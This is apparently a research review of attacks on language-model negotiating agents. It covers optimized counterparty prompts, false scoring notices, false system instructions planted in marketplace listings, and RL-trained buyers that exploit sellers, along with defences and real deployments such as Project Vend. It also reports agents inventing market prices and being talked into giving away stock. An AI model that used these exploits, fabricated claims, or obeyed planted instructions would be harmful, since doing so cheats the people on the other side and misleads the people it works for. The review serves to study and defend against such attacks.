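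The other results fit this explanation better. The policy that practised on DeepSeek agreed least often with its copy but transferred well to GLM. Untrained DeepSeek, which had no practice partner to overfit to, agreed with itself only 75.3% of the time. The method that Wang, Cai and colleagues propose trains two agents together, each with its own weights and reward. These agents also did well against GLM and DeepSeek, but they reached agreement with their own copies in only about 71% of scenarios, compared with 97.4% with each other.

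### Practising on several partners

An attacker who doesn't know the target could practise on several stand-ins, so that tricks that work on only one are rewarded less. Wang, Cai and colleagues tried this on a different task, where a sales agent phones possible car buyers and asks to add them as contacts on the messaging app WeChat. The agent started from a model trained on about 50,000 real calls. GPT-5.5 then played 500 customers, and the agent called each one three times. The table shows how many customers agreed at least once.

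| Training of the sales agent | Customers who agreed at least once |
|---|---|
| Real calls only | 62.8% |
| Then practice on three models (DeepSeek, GLM and a large Qwen) | 64.2% |
| Then practice on a small Qwen customer | 78.8% |
| Then practice on DeepSeek | 84.6% |
| Then practice with a customer that was also learning | 89.6% |

Practice with three partners barely helped the agent, while practice with DeepSeek alone helped it a great deal. Wang, Cai and colleagues suggest that what the agent learned from one partner interfered with what it learned from another. They did not test this explanation, and they report a single run, which may have improved the agent so little simply because it went badly. The task also has no price to divide, so the result may be weak evidence about bargaining.

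Other research suggests that more variety in training helps. *LOGIGEN* (2026), a study of agents that complete tasks for a simulated user, describes how an agent can learn to prompt one particular simulator in ways that draw out extra hints, which raises its training reward without making it better at the tasks. Making the simulator's replies more random reduced the problem. Bergemann and colleagues also recommend training against a range of opponents, to avoid strategies that work on only one.

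Training with a partner that keeps learning gave the best results in both tasks, although the gain in the item game was modest. The larger co-trained agents scored between 0.56 and 0.63 overall against GLM and DeepSeek, compared with 0.52 and 0.53 for the policy that had practised on DeepSeek. In the sales task, the co-trained agent's success with one fixed customer model rose and then declined as its training partner changed. That decline is acceptable for a general negotiator, but an attacker with access to the target customer would want to keep practising on it.

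### A trained buyer meets new sellers

The best evidence that exploits carry over comes from the buyer that opened at $10 for a $70 cologne. Liu and colleagues tested it against a GPT-5.4 seller it had not faced before and against three hostile versions of its original seller. Each hostile version used the same Qwen model, with a short paragraph added to its prompt telling it to beg, insult the buyer or refuse almost every offer. Because the model was the same, these three tests mainly show whether the exploit works when the seller's manner changes, rather than whether it works on a different agent.

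| Seller | Trained buyer's reward | Deals | Trained buyer's share of surplus in deals | Untrained GPT-5.4 buyer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.77 | 92% | 84% | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 75% | about 54% | 0.18 |
| Begging | 0.70 | 77% | about 91% | 0.38 |
| Insulting | 0.50 | 73% | about 68% | 0.23 |
| Stubborn | 0.12 | 40% | about 33% | 0.03 |

The shares marked "about" are corrected from the published figures. Liu and colleagues define the buyer's bargained ratio as its share of the surplus in successful deals only. Their figures for the original seller fit that definition, since 92% of 0.84 is about 0.77. Against GPT-5.4, however, they report 0.4081 for both the ratio and the reward, with identical standard errors, although a quarter of the negotiations failed. The two could match only if the ratio counted failed negotiations as 0. Dividing 0.408 by the 75% deal rate gives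 about 54% of the surplus per deal. The trained buyer's ratios against the hostile sellers show the same pattern, so the table also corrects those.

This makes the transfer look somewhat stronger. The trained buyer still took more than half the surplus when it closed a deal with GPT-5.4, while the untrained GPT-5.4 buyer took about 20%. The rest of the trained buyer's loss came from closing fewer deals.

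The trained buyer's reward was 47% lower against GPT-5.4 than against the original seller. Liu and colleagues conclude that it learned transferable strategies and did not merely exploit patterns in its training partner. The untrained buyers help to check this because they had practised on neither seller. Five of them had earned clearly positive rewards from the original seller, and their rewards were 54% to 69% lower against GPT-5.4. So GPT-5.4 was a tougher seller for all six of these buyers, and the trained buyer lost a smaller share of its reward than the other five.

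In absolute terms, its lead over the GPT-5.4 buyer shrank from 0.36 to 0.23, so about three-fifths of the advantage remained after the change of seller. The rest may have depended on the original seller's habits, or the new seller may have been tougher and left less for any buyer to win.

The stubborn seller reduced the trained buyer's reward far more than the GPT-5.4 seller did, although it ran on the same model the buyer had trained against. Changing a seller's prompt can evidently reduce the reward from an exploit more than changing its model. The stubborn seller was hard for every buyer, though, and the untrained GPT-5.4 buyer closed under 7% of its deals with it. The paper's main text gives that untrained buyer lower rewards against the insulting and stubborn sellers than the appendix does, and the table uses the appendix figures.

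### Offers, wording and format

The size and timing of offers probably carry over best, because almost any negotiator has to react to an opening number. In the tournament that Bergemann and colleagues ran, o3, the seller with the highest opening prices, took 88.4% of the surplus in its deals with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 67.7% in its deals with a copy of itself. Patience was also associated with larger shares. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took the second-largest share in both roles, negotiated for about seven rounds on average, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave up or settled after fewer than six as a buyer and took the smallest share. Both patterns are only associations.

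Training experiments offer some support. When Bergemann and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model to imitate DeepSeek-R1's negotiations, its share as a buyer rose from 11.2% to 36.1% against o3-mini, which it had not faced before. On the cheapest items the share rose from 1.8% to 31.5%, so the model had learned to scale its offers to the item and had not just memorized prices. However, because the model was trained to imitate a tougher bargainer and was not optimized against a particular opponent, its gains show that general bargaining habits transfer but not that exploits do.

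A trained agent can carry a habit into a market that the habit no longer suits. Liu and colleagues' harder test of the multi-buyer seller used five buyers and let them choose their own opening offers. These buyers were saved at three points in the same training run as the buyer the seller had trained against, so the main change was in the market. The seller kept holding out for high prices, and its score per deal rose from 0.70 to 0.77. But it closed only 71% of its negotiations, down from 83%, while untrained GPT-5.1's rate rose from 68% to 95%. The highest opening offer now usually came from the richest buyer, so finding that buyer took less skill. The trained seller's lead in reward over GPT-5.1 fell from 0.46 to 0.14.

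The most extreme outcomes depend more on the target. The o3 buyer that got GPT-4.1 to sell at a loss did so almost as often with Gemini 2.5 Flash (in 9.5% of the cases where no worthwhile deal existed), but never with a copy of itself. Relying on a new target to abandon its reservation price is therefore riskier for an attacker than relying on it to concede a better price.

It is harder to predict whether exploits that rely on wording will carry over. After reinforcement learning, the buyer trained by Hua and colleagues used phrases such as "final offer" and "firm limit" in 13.3% of its messages, and it invented some of the market prices it cited. Any negotiator can understand these claims, but they work only if the negotiator believes them. There is less reason to expect carryover from a phrase that happens to trigger concessions in one model, like the prompts that drew hints from the simulated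 user. The false scoring notices from the prompt search may fall in between, since they are easy to understand but depend on how much the target trusts official-looking text.

Exploits that rely on an agent's format and closing routines are probably the most specific to that agent. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) reports a related failure in a market where software agents competed for scarce demand. A policy trained only in isolated negotiations made far fewer matches once rivals were present. The same design trained among rivals avoided that problem, but failed because its inputs took different values in use than in training.

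This ranking is an inference, because none of these experiments separates the effect of the buyer's offers from that of its messages. An experiment could do this by replaying the trained buyer's offers to an unfamiliar seller with neutral messages, and then sending an ordinary buyer's offers with the trained buyer's messages.

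## Which defences hold when the counterparty adapts to them

A defended agent is still a fixed agent, so the counterparty can start its search again. In Go, extra training protected KataGo from the original cyclic attacker only until that attacker trained again. A defence counts only if a counterparty that trains again, this time against the defended agent, does no better than the old one did. For an old counterparty π and a defended target σ′, the definition of a best response gives

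U(π, σ′) ≤ U(BR(σ′), σ′)

A test with the old counterparty measures the left side, but an adaptive counterparty can work its way towards the right.

Retraining from scratch can be cheap. *The Art of Saying No*, an anonymous conference submission, describes training a mid-sized model as a negotiator twice, in about 41,000 practice negotiations each time. It puts the total computing cost, including all tests, at about $250.

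### Rules distilled from losing transcripts

In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang and colleagues used the results of their attack to build a defence. They kept the target's most damaging negotiations with the optimized counterparty. In three of the games, these were the ones that left the target with a negative surplus, and in the auction, they were the ones in which the counterparty made a profit of at least 25 on an item worth 30. The target's own model then summarized the target's recurring mistakes in a short list of notes, which the researchers placed before the target's original prompt.

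The hardened agents then negotiated against the counterparty that had produced the transcripts. The table shows the target's average surplus when the two sides split 100 and each has costs of 30.

| Target agent | Original prompt | With distilled rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | −25.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | −24.45 | 5.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
| GLM-4.6 | −15.25 | 4.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | −13.10 | 9.30 |
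| Kimi-K2 | −2.40 | 5.70 |

Every average became positive, but none reached 10. Before the search, the counterparty had accepted a roughly even split, worth about 20 to each side. The confidence interval reported for Qwen3-32B has zero width, so the model seems to have earned exactly 5 in every episode by accepting 35 of the 100. That left the counterparty with 35 of the surplus of 40, even though it had optimized its prompt against a target without the rules.

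The choice of transcripts may explain this. The collection excluded deals that left the target with a surplus of 1, so the agent could learn from the notes to refuse losses but could learn little about poor deals. Similarly, the counterparty no longer made 25 or more in any auction episode, but a profit of 24 would not have counted as a failure.

Wang and colleagues say little about counterparties that adapt to the rules. They mention preliminary evidence, without figures, that the hardened agents still do well against re-optimized counterparties in most settings, and that a minority of cases need more rounds of attack and repair. They also don't report how the hardened agents treat ordinary partners, who might lose good deals if an agent has become too suspicious.

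Such rules probably last longer if they are more general. A rule that nothing the other side writes can change the scoring covers every false notice about scoring, while a rule against messages from a "proctor" covers only those messages. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) gives some hope because it found that rephrasing a request gains an attacker little and that the choice of receiving agent matters more. But its prompts barred the requesting agents from using threats, coercion or deception, so it did not test the messages that did the most damage here.

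### Price limits enforced by software

Software can check the target's answer before sending it and turn any acceptance below a set limit into a refusal. Unlike an instruction in the prompt, this check can't be overridden by persuasion. A false notice that the two shares appear in the wrong order may confuse the model, but the check uses the numbers in the formal offer. The limit has to come from the owner's records, because a counterparty may be able to talk the model into supplying the wrong one during the negotiation.

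In the earlier split of 100, a check with its floor at the target's cost of 30 blocks the deal in which GPT-OSS-120B accepted 5, so the counterparty's old demand earns nothing. A counterparty that searches again will find it can ask for at most 70. If the target accepts whatever the check allows, the counterparty gets all 40 of the surplus and the target gets 0, the same as if it had walked away.

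The trained buyer that haggled over the $70 cologne came close to this. It had practised against a seller with such a floor and took 84% of the surplus in its deals.

A higher floor protects the target more. If the target knew that the counterparty's cost was 30, it could set its floor just below 70 and take nearly everything, but it usually doesn't know the cost. Suppose the cost is equally likely to be 20, 30, 40, 50 or 60, and every counterparty has learned the floor and offers exactly that amount unless it would lose money. Failed negotiations count as 0 in the averages below.

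| Floor | Negotiations that end in a deal | Target's average surplus | Counterparty's average surplus | Average surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 40 | 100% | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 50 | 80% | 16 | 12 | 2 |
| 60 | 60% | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| 70 | 40% | 16 | 2 | 12 |
| 80 | 20% | 10 | 0 | 20 |

The target earns the most with a floor of 60, but loses two deals in five. With a floor of 50, it earns almost as much and loses only one in five. Further training can't lower these earnings, because they were calculated for a counterparty that already knows the floor and responds to it perfectly. In effect the floor is a posted price, like that of the seller who asks 70 for the bicycle and never moves. The target can still ask for more from partners who haven't learned the floor.

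*The Art of Saying No* estimates how a stricter limit affects an agent's results. It takes the finished deals of one trained agent in three games with several items or terms, and calculates which would have met different score floors. With a floor at 20% of the maximum score, 79% of negotiations would have ended in a deal, with an average score of 0.66. With a floor at 60%, the average deal would have scored 0.75, but only 53% of negotiations would have ended in one. Counting failed talks as 0, the average fell from about 0.52 to 0.40. This probably overstates the loss, because an agent that ran into the floor could have gone on bargaining.

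The counterparty's patience also matters. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test for language-model negotiators, uses simulated partners that can walk away after a certain round, but only if the agent's current offer is worse for them than no deal. They are more or less likely to leave depending on how far the offer falls short and how close the round limit is. The people who faced Facebook's agent in 2017 also walked away from deals that were better than nothing, so a high floor may lose more human partners than simulated ones.

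### Rewards for walking away

Whether a trained agent refuses bad deals depends partly on how its reward scores failure to reach a deal. Tabacof and Joglekar penalised their sellers so heavily for ending without a deal that even the worst feasible contract scored higher. A seller that fully learned this reward would prefer any feasible contract to none, and a counterparty that knew this could hold out for the contract it liked best. Their buyers weren't learning, so none of them exploited this preference.

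A low rate of failed talks can be hard to interpret. Hua and colleagues report that failed negotiations fell from 4.5% with imitation training alone to 0.5% with reinforcement learning, while the agent's concessions became more selective than those of the original model. The agent may bargain better, or it may have become reluctant to leave. Only a test against a counterparty trained to push it would show which.

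*The Art of Saying No* tries the opposite incentive. For games with several items, let ρ be the agent's score as a fraction of the maximum. The reward is then

- ρ for a deal with ρ of at least 0.4,
- −0.5 for a deal below that,
- 0 for no deal.

The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-30B with this threshold and another with a plain reward of ρ for every deal, both against a frozen copy of the original model. In the 2017 game of books, hats and balls, the plain agent closed 90% of its negotiations and averaged 0.55 per deal, while the threshold agent closed 78% and averaged 0.70. With failures counted as 0, the plain agent averaged 0.50 per negotiation and the threshold agent 0.55. By the same measure, they averaged 0.45 and 0.44 in a game about camping supplies, and 0.57 and 0.58 in a job negotiation that neither had trained on. The threshold made the agent more selective but had little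 effect on its average score per negotiation.

The largest difference appeared in haggling over Amazon products, where the threshold did not apply. The threshold agent's average share of the surplus was 0.80, compared with 0.47 for the plain agent. The researchers suggest that tolerance for walking away carried over into lower opening offers, but each reward had only one training run, so the gap could also be due to chance.

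Neither result held with a different seller. Against GPT-5.4, the threshold agent's share on these products fell to 0.01 and the plain agent's to −0.02, while an untrained GPT-5.4 buyer got 0.27. The threshold agent still closed 87% of these negotiations, so on average it was paying about its entire budget. Although it had learned to reject bad divisions of hats and balls, it accepted bad prices. GPT-5.4 had not even trained against the threshold agent, and the paper includes no opponent that had.

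Training can also weaken an agent's existing refusals. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* reports a loss of refusal after fine-tuning. Bergemann and colleagues found that the smaller model sold at a loss to o3-mini in 4% of the cases where no worthwhile deal existed, and in 6.5% after reinforcement learning against a different opponent. They propose an explicit penalty for such deals and a training schedule that teaches the agent to respect its limit before rewarding it for surplus.

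### Training against opponents that change

An agent that trains against one frozen opponent may keep any weakness that this opponent doesn't exploit. Wang and colleagues therefore propose a loop in which the agent trains on data from the current counterparty, a new counterparty trains against the improved agent, and the researchers measure exploitability again. Each round tests the agent against a counterparty that has adapted to it, but the loop isn't guaranteed to end. In Go, the attacker was still winning many of its games after nine rounds.

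When two sides keep adapting to each other, their strategies may cycle without converging. Martin and Sandholm address this by keeping an ensemble of ten candidate best responses for each player. The player's strategy trains against whichever response currently does best. All ten keep improving, but the better ones get larger updates, so each can specialize in one kind of behaviour instead of starting over whenever the strategy changes. The method converged in several small games, such as three-player matching pennies, where the older methods in the comparison diverged.

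None of these games was a negotiation. In bargaining, an agent could have zero exploitability after such training and still give away nearly all of the surplus, like the seller that accepts 41 for the bicycle.

DeepMind used a related idea on a much larger scale in AlphaStar, its 2019 program for the strategy game StarCraft II. The training league contained main agents, frozen copies of earlier agents, and *exploiters* trained to find weaknesses in the others. The main agents had to keep beating old opponents while facing new exploiters. AlphaStar reached the top rank on the public server, but strong results against people don't establish how it would do against a fresh exploiter, as KataGo's history shows.

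Research on language-model negotiators has only simpler versions of this. Two agents that trained together did better against unfamiliar partners than agents that trained with a fixed partner, but nobody then trained an attacker against them. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that an agent could practise against earlier versions of itself. Kolluri and Zhu, in a student project at Stanford, warn that self-play can degrade a model's messages or its strategy, and recommend opponents with varied personas. These precautions are sensible, but the only evidence so far on whether they stop an adaptive counterparty comes from other games.

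### Planned and randomized offers

A designer can also use a solver instead of the language model to generate offers. In *ASTRA* (Kwon, Hae and colleagues, 2025), the agent first interprets the other side's behaviour. A linear-programming solver, which finds the best value of a formula under fixed constraints, then generates candidate offers. The agent picks one by weighing several negotiating tactics and the chance that the other side will accept. The researchers tested this agent in simulations and with human evaluators, but not against a counterparty trained to beat it.

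How much such a planner protects the agent depends on its inputs. If it uses only formal offers and the owner's own figures, false notices can't affect it, but it also can't use what honest partners say about their needs. If it estimates the partner's priorities from the conversation, feigned interest can mislead it, as it did the dialogue models of 2017. The planner is also still a fixed policy, and if it concedes on a schedule, a buyer can beat it by waiting.

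Randomness makes a policy harder to predict. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move at random with equal probability cannot be exploited. In negotiation games, the benefit of randomness depends on how predictability harms the agent.

Consider the auction from Wang and colleagues' experiment, where the item is worth 30 to both bidders. If the target always bids 15, the counterparty learns to bid slightly more and makes almost 15 every time, while the target makes nothing. Now let the target draw its bid at random between 0 and 30. A counterparty that bids b wins with probability b/30, so its expected profit is

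(30 − b) × b/30

The counterparty's expected profit is largest at b = 15, where it equals 7.5. The target wins the other half of the auctions at an average price of 22.5 and earns 3.75 per auction. Randomizing has halved the counterparty's profit and given the target a profit.

In the split of 100, the same trick backfires. With a known floor of 50, the counterparty offers 50 and each side earns 20. Suppose the target instead draws its floor at random between 40 and 60, and the counterparty can make one offer x. The counterparty's expected profit is

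(70 − x) × (x − 40)/20

The best offer for the counterparty is 55, which succeeds three times out of four. The counterparty earns 11.25 on average, but the target earns only 18.75, less than with the fixed floor, because a quarter of the deals fail. If the counterparty can make many offers, it can start at 40 and raise its offer in small steps until the target accepts. Both then average 20, the same as with the fixed floor. Unlike a known bid, which the other side can beat by a little, a known floor lets the other side see what it has to pay.

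A language model's wording already varies between sessions, but randomizing as a defence requires choosing the right probabilities for its offers. No trained counterparty described so far faced a target that deliberately randomized its limits, so this defence remains theoretical for negotiation.

### Steering an agent that learns

An agent could also change its behaviour between sessions, so that old exploits stop working. For example, one prompt in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) instructs a language model to list five strategies at every turn and choose among them based on its past interactions with the same opponent. A counterparty can instead exploit the way such an agent learns, because that stays fixed.

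The theory of this problem measures learning by *regret*, which *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) defines as the difference between what the learner earned and what the best single action would have earned against the same sequence of opposing moves. A *no-regret* learner is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. This is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the comparison takes the opponent's moves as given, when the opponent chooses them with the learner in mind.

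Suppose a buyer offers 41 for the bicycle in every session and never goes higher. The seller's cost is 40, so it forgoes a profit of 1 each time it refuses. To keep its average regret close to zero, the seller has to accept in nearly all sessions, so it learns to give the buyer 39 of the 40 in surplus.

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that, under mild assumptions, a counterparty can earn close to the *Stackelberg value*, V, per round against any no-regret learner. V is the amount per round that the counterparty could earn by publicly committing to a strategy and letting the learner respond as well as possible. It is never less than the counterparty would earn in a Nash equilibrium. In games where one side's gain is the other's loss, or where the learner has only two options, the counterparty can't earn more than V per round in the long run.

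Even a counterparty that gets no more than V can leave its partner badly off. In the earlier example, two firms gain 10 each from an honest deal, and a cheater gains 25. Suppose the cheated firm loses 10, and the honest firm keeps dealing as long as dealing has paid off overall. The cheater honours the first fifty deals, which puts its partner 500 ahead, and then breaks the next fifty. The partner ends up at 0 and has no regret, because refusing every deal would also have earned it 0. The cheater averages 17.5 per deal, which is V in this game. A fixed rule of never dealing again after one breach would have left the partner with 490.

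With three or more options, some learners can lose still more. Many standard algorithms are *mean-based*, which means they nearly always choose the option with the best total record so far. Deng and colleagues show that in some games a counterparty can earn more than V per round against every learner of this type. The counterparty can change its behaviour while the option that would now protect the learner still has a poor record from earlier rounds, so the learner switches to that option too late.

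A stricter kind of learner, called *no-swap-regret*, closes this gap. For each action it chose, no other action would have done much better in the rounds where it chose that one. Deng and colleagues prove that no counterparty can earn more than V per round against such a learner in the long run, and a known construction turns any no-regret algorithm into a no-swap-regret one. This limits the learner's loss, but the firm in the example would still end up with nothing.

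*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) proves that finding the best plan against a mean-based learner is computationally hard, so probably no fast method works in every case. This offers little protection in practice, because a counterparty needs only a profitable plan, not the best one.

A learner may do better by deliberately tolerating some regret. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* describes one that sets itself a regret budget and uses it to act against an opponent that is still exploring. A seller that refuses 41 for a hundred sessions gives up 100. If the buyer then tries 60, the seller earns 19 more per session than it would have at 41 and recovers the loss in six sessions. But a buyer that knows the size of the budget can keep offering 41 until the seller has used it up.

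## Whether bargaining agents in real use can be attacked this way

During training, these counterparties could start another practice negotiation at any time, without objection from the other side. A real attacker needs many cheap sessions with the target agent or a good copy of it, and the target has to stay the same while the attacker learns. The attacker also has to see how each negotiation turns out, and the stakes have to exceed the cost of searching for an exploit. Seeing the outcome is usually easy, since both sides of a sale know the price and each knows its own costs. Getting enough practice sessions is the hardest condition to meet.

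### How many sessions a search takes

Wang and colleagues' prompt search would take about 1,200 negotiations per target if it tried each prompt 20 times, or about 60 if it tried each prompt once. Trying each once might be enough against a very weak target. The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning needed about 30,000 negotiations.

The table shows how long three kinds of attacker would take to collect that many sessions with a live target. The rates are assumptions, chosen only to show the scale.

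| Attacker | Assumed rate | 60 sessions | 1,200 sessions | 30,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier that renegotiates every quarter | 4 a year | 15 years | 300 years | 7,500 years |
| Shopper who chats with a shop's agent | 10 a day | 6 days | 4 months | 8 years |
| Marketplace seller that buyers' agents contact | 200 a day | 7 hours | 6 days | 5 months |

The marketplace seller is by far the best placed to attack this way, because it can practice during its ordinary business. It can try a different sales pitch on each batch of customers without looking unusual, since firms already test different versions of web pages this way. But the customers' agents have to resemble each other. If most of them run on the same model, the seller is in effect negotiating with one target thousands of times.

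A shopper who opens ten chats a day and rarely buys anything will stand out. Practice sessions that end in a deal can also cost money, because an offer that the shop's agent accepts may be binding. If half of 1,200 sessions ended in the purchase of a $20 item, the shopper would spend $12,000 on possibly unwanted items.

An attacker can avoid both problems by practising on a copy of the target. It rents the model it believes the target uses, gives it plausible instructions and bargains with it in private. In *The Art of Saying No*, practice negotiations with a mid-sized model cost about 0.3 cents each. Even at 10 cents each with a frontier model, 1,200 negotiations would cost only $120. The attacker could then try its best few prompts on the real target, whose owner would see a handful of normal-looking negotiations. How well this works depends on how closely the copy matches the target. Liu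 and colleagues' buyer, for example, lost part of its lead when it met an unfamiliar seller.

### Suppliers facing an automated buyer

The largest commercial use of negotiating agents with published figures is in procurement, where they bargain with a company's suppliers. Most of the figures come from Pactum, the vendor that employs Pungas. Pactum's *Enterprise procurement, already autonomous* states that more than 50 large companies run $55 billion of spending through its system. Fortune (2021) described the original market as the "long tail" of contracts too small for human negotiators to give much attention. In an early three-month pilot with 89 Walmart Canada suppliers, the agent reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers invited, against a target of 20%, according to ProcureCon Supply Chain. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* reports Pactum's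 later claim that Walmart saved an average of 3% in negotiations with 2,000 suppliers at once.

The sums involved are large enough to attract an attacker. Pactum's *How Honeywell is Running Autonomous Procurement at Enterprise Scale* reports more than 2,500 negotiations and $500 million of spending. If both totals cover the same contracts, the average negotiation is worth about $200,000. Pactum says it creates $42,000 of value per $1 million negotiated (Procurement Magazine, 2025), which would be $8,400 on that average contract. A supplier that learned to avoid half of this concession would keep $4,200, many times the cost of searching for an exploit on a copy of the agent. The same magazine lists Pactum's largest single deal at $140.5 million, and 1% of that is $1.4 million.

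Suppliers have far fewer chances to practise, though. Pactum's *Capture savings* describes campaigns a buyer runs across hundreds or thousands of suppliers at once. A supplier in such a campaign probably can't restart the conversation to try another argument, and 1,200 practice sessions would equal nearly half of Honeywell's total.

Copying the target is also harder here. Pactum describes a system that combines supplier data, benchmarks and past results, and works within price thresholds and contract terms that the customer's staff set before any conversation starts. An outsider who rents a language model has none of this. The thresholds also rule out the most extreme losses, though a counterparty can still push the agent to those limits.

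Some of these agents may not stay fixed either. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, a page from MIT's logistics research centre (CTL), reports that the AI at the shipping company Maersk got better prices after more rounds with a given supplier, so repetition helped the automated buyer. If suppliers begin to use standard agents of their own, a procurement platform with thousands of past negotiations will have practised against those agents much more than any supplier has practised against the platform. A company that sells negotiating agents to suppliers could make up the difference by pooling its clients' experience. With 300 clients each negotiating four times a year, it would have 1,200 sessions annually.

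The published savings compare new terms with old ones, so they don't show how well a determined supplier could do. Suppose a supplier is willing to cut its price by 6% but uses a well-practised tactic to hold the cut to 3%. The buyer records a saving equal to Walmart's average and counts the negotiation as a success.

### A shop agent that people talked out of its stock

The clearest evidence that people can manipulate a working commercial agent comes from Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, setting prices and dealing with customers over Slack. In the first phase, employees goaded the agent into selling tungsten cubes and other products at a substantial loss.

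In the second phase, the researchers used newer models, showed the agent what it had paid for its stock, and required it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The shop largely stopped having loss-making weeks, but the agent still accepted unsupported claims. After a staff member claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the shop's AI manager, the agent announced that an employee named Mihir had been elected the actual chief executive.

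The AI manager was supposed to impose discipline. It cut discounts by about 80% and halved free items, but it tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which also gave up revenue. It rejected more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic notes that the manager ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots.

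Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try both versions of the setup. They talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all of its inventory, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). Losses from the trials exceeded $1,000, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025).

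The staff made these attacks casually, for fun. Nobody varied the messages systematically or measured which ones earned the most, so the results don't show how much an optimized counterparty could have taken. In some ways the staff had ideal conditions, with months of access, visible outcomes and no penalty for failing, but they eventually lost interest, which an automated search would not do. The agent also changed during this time, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, with new tools and instructions. An exact phrase that worked on one version might have failed on the next, but the agent remained accommodating after both upgrades.

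Agents have since taken on larger shops. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (April 2026) described Andon Market, a boutique where an agent handles pricing, customers and vendors. Customers and vendors would both profit from learning such an agent's habits.

### Markets where agents deal with agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what happens when both sides of a sale use an agent. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then negotiated for them without further human involvement. The employees later exchanged the actual goods. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

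Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market, for four in all. In two of the four, each participant had an even chance of getting the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, when the average price was about $20. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65 in one version, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another.

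The participants didn't notice that the weaker agent got them worse deals. They gave the two models' deals average fairness ratings of 4.05 and 4.06, on a scale where 4 is fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results. If people can't tell that a weaker agent has cost them a tenth of the price, they are unlikely to notice an exploit that costs them the same amount.

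Participants who told their agents to negotiate aggressively did not get significantly better prices. This is compatible with the prompt search nearly doubling a counterparty's profit, even against its own model, because each participant wrote only one set of instructions and never got to compare it with others. Anthropic also didn't design the market to be especially competitive or adversarial, so the market provides no estimate of what an optimized attack would achieve. The attack might not be worthwhile at these prices. If an exploit saved a buyer $2.45 per item, as using Opus did, the buyer would need 49 purchases to recover $120 spent on a search.

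A larger simulated market shows that simple tactics can already work on buyers' agents. In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), up to 100 customer agents looked for a restaurant or contractor among 300 business agents. Some businesses added manipulative text to their descriptions, such as fake awards, invented reviews, warnings about competitors or false system instructions. These had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the false instructions often redirected all payments from GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and a small Qwen model to the manipulative business.

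The researchers wrote these texts by hand and did not optimize them against any model, so the texts resemble the newsroom's tricks more than the prompt search. The markets were also static, with no agent learning from earlier rounds. The stronger models resisted these texts, but optimization has overturned similar results elsewhere, and nobody has tried it here.

Buyers' agents had a more serious weakness, which a seller could exploit without deception. They took the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of cases and almost never took the third, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Even Sonnet 4.5, which the manipulative texts hardly affected, always took the first proposal in some conditions. A seller that varied its response time would discover this from its own sales records within days. It might then raise its prices too, because a customer that doesn't wait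 for a second proposal can't compare prices. In the simulation, customers valued a suitable order at twice its average price, so a seller had ample room to charge more. Bansal and colleagues did not test how much more a fast seller could charge.

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) revised a hostile prompt for agents in a simulated market by hand over six versions, fixing the failures of each version in the next. Early versions spread general disinformation with little effect, because honest agents trusted a public ledger over unverified claims. Agents using the sixth version sent private messages that turned trading partners against each other and wasted their time with large bait proposals. This reduced honest agents' results by 13.3%. The attackers wanted to damage the market rather than profit from it, so this is sabotage and not exploitation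 in bargaining. But it shows that a few revisions can get an attack past a defence that stopped its early versions.

### The absence of known cases

A brief search of news reports and research papers found no case of anyone optimizing a counterparty against a negotiating agent in commercial use. The search could easily have missed one, and a real attack might never become public, because the attacker profits from keeping it quiet, supply contracts are usually confidential, and the victim may not know about it. Wang and colleagues point out that the messages their own search produced may look harmless to a conventional security review.

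The lack of public reports is some evidence against widespread attacks, but almost none against a few isolated ones. Suppose one victim in twenty would discover the attack and report it. A single attack would then have a 95% chance of going unreported, while the chance that 50 attacks all went unreported would be 0.95^50, or about 8%. The lack of reports is also stronger evidence against crude exploits than subtle ones, because an agent that gives away a games console is more likely to be noticed than one that pays a supplier 2% too much.

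Nor does it show that deployed agents would withstand an attack, since KataGo also went years without a known exploit.

### What the operator can limit

An operator can restrict how often each counterparty may negotiate. With a limit of ten sessions a month, an attacker whose search needs 1,200 sessions would take ten years. With 100 accounts, the same search would take about five weeks, so the limit works only if the operator can stop one party from opening many accounts. This is easier in procurement, where the buyer already knows its suppliers. A web shop would have to ask casual visitors to identify themselves and would lose some honest customers.

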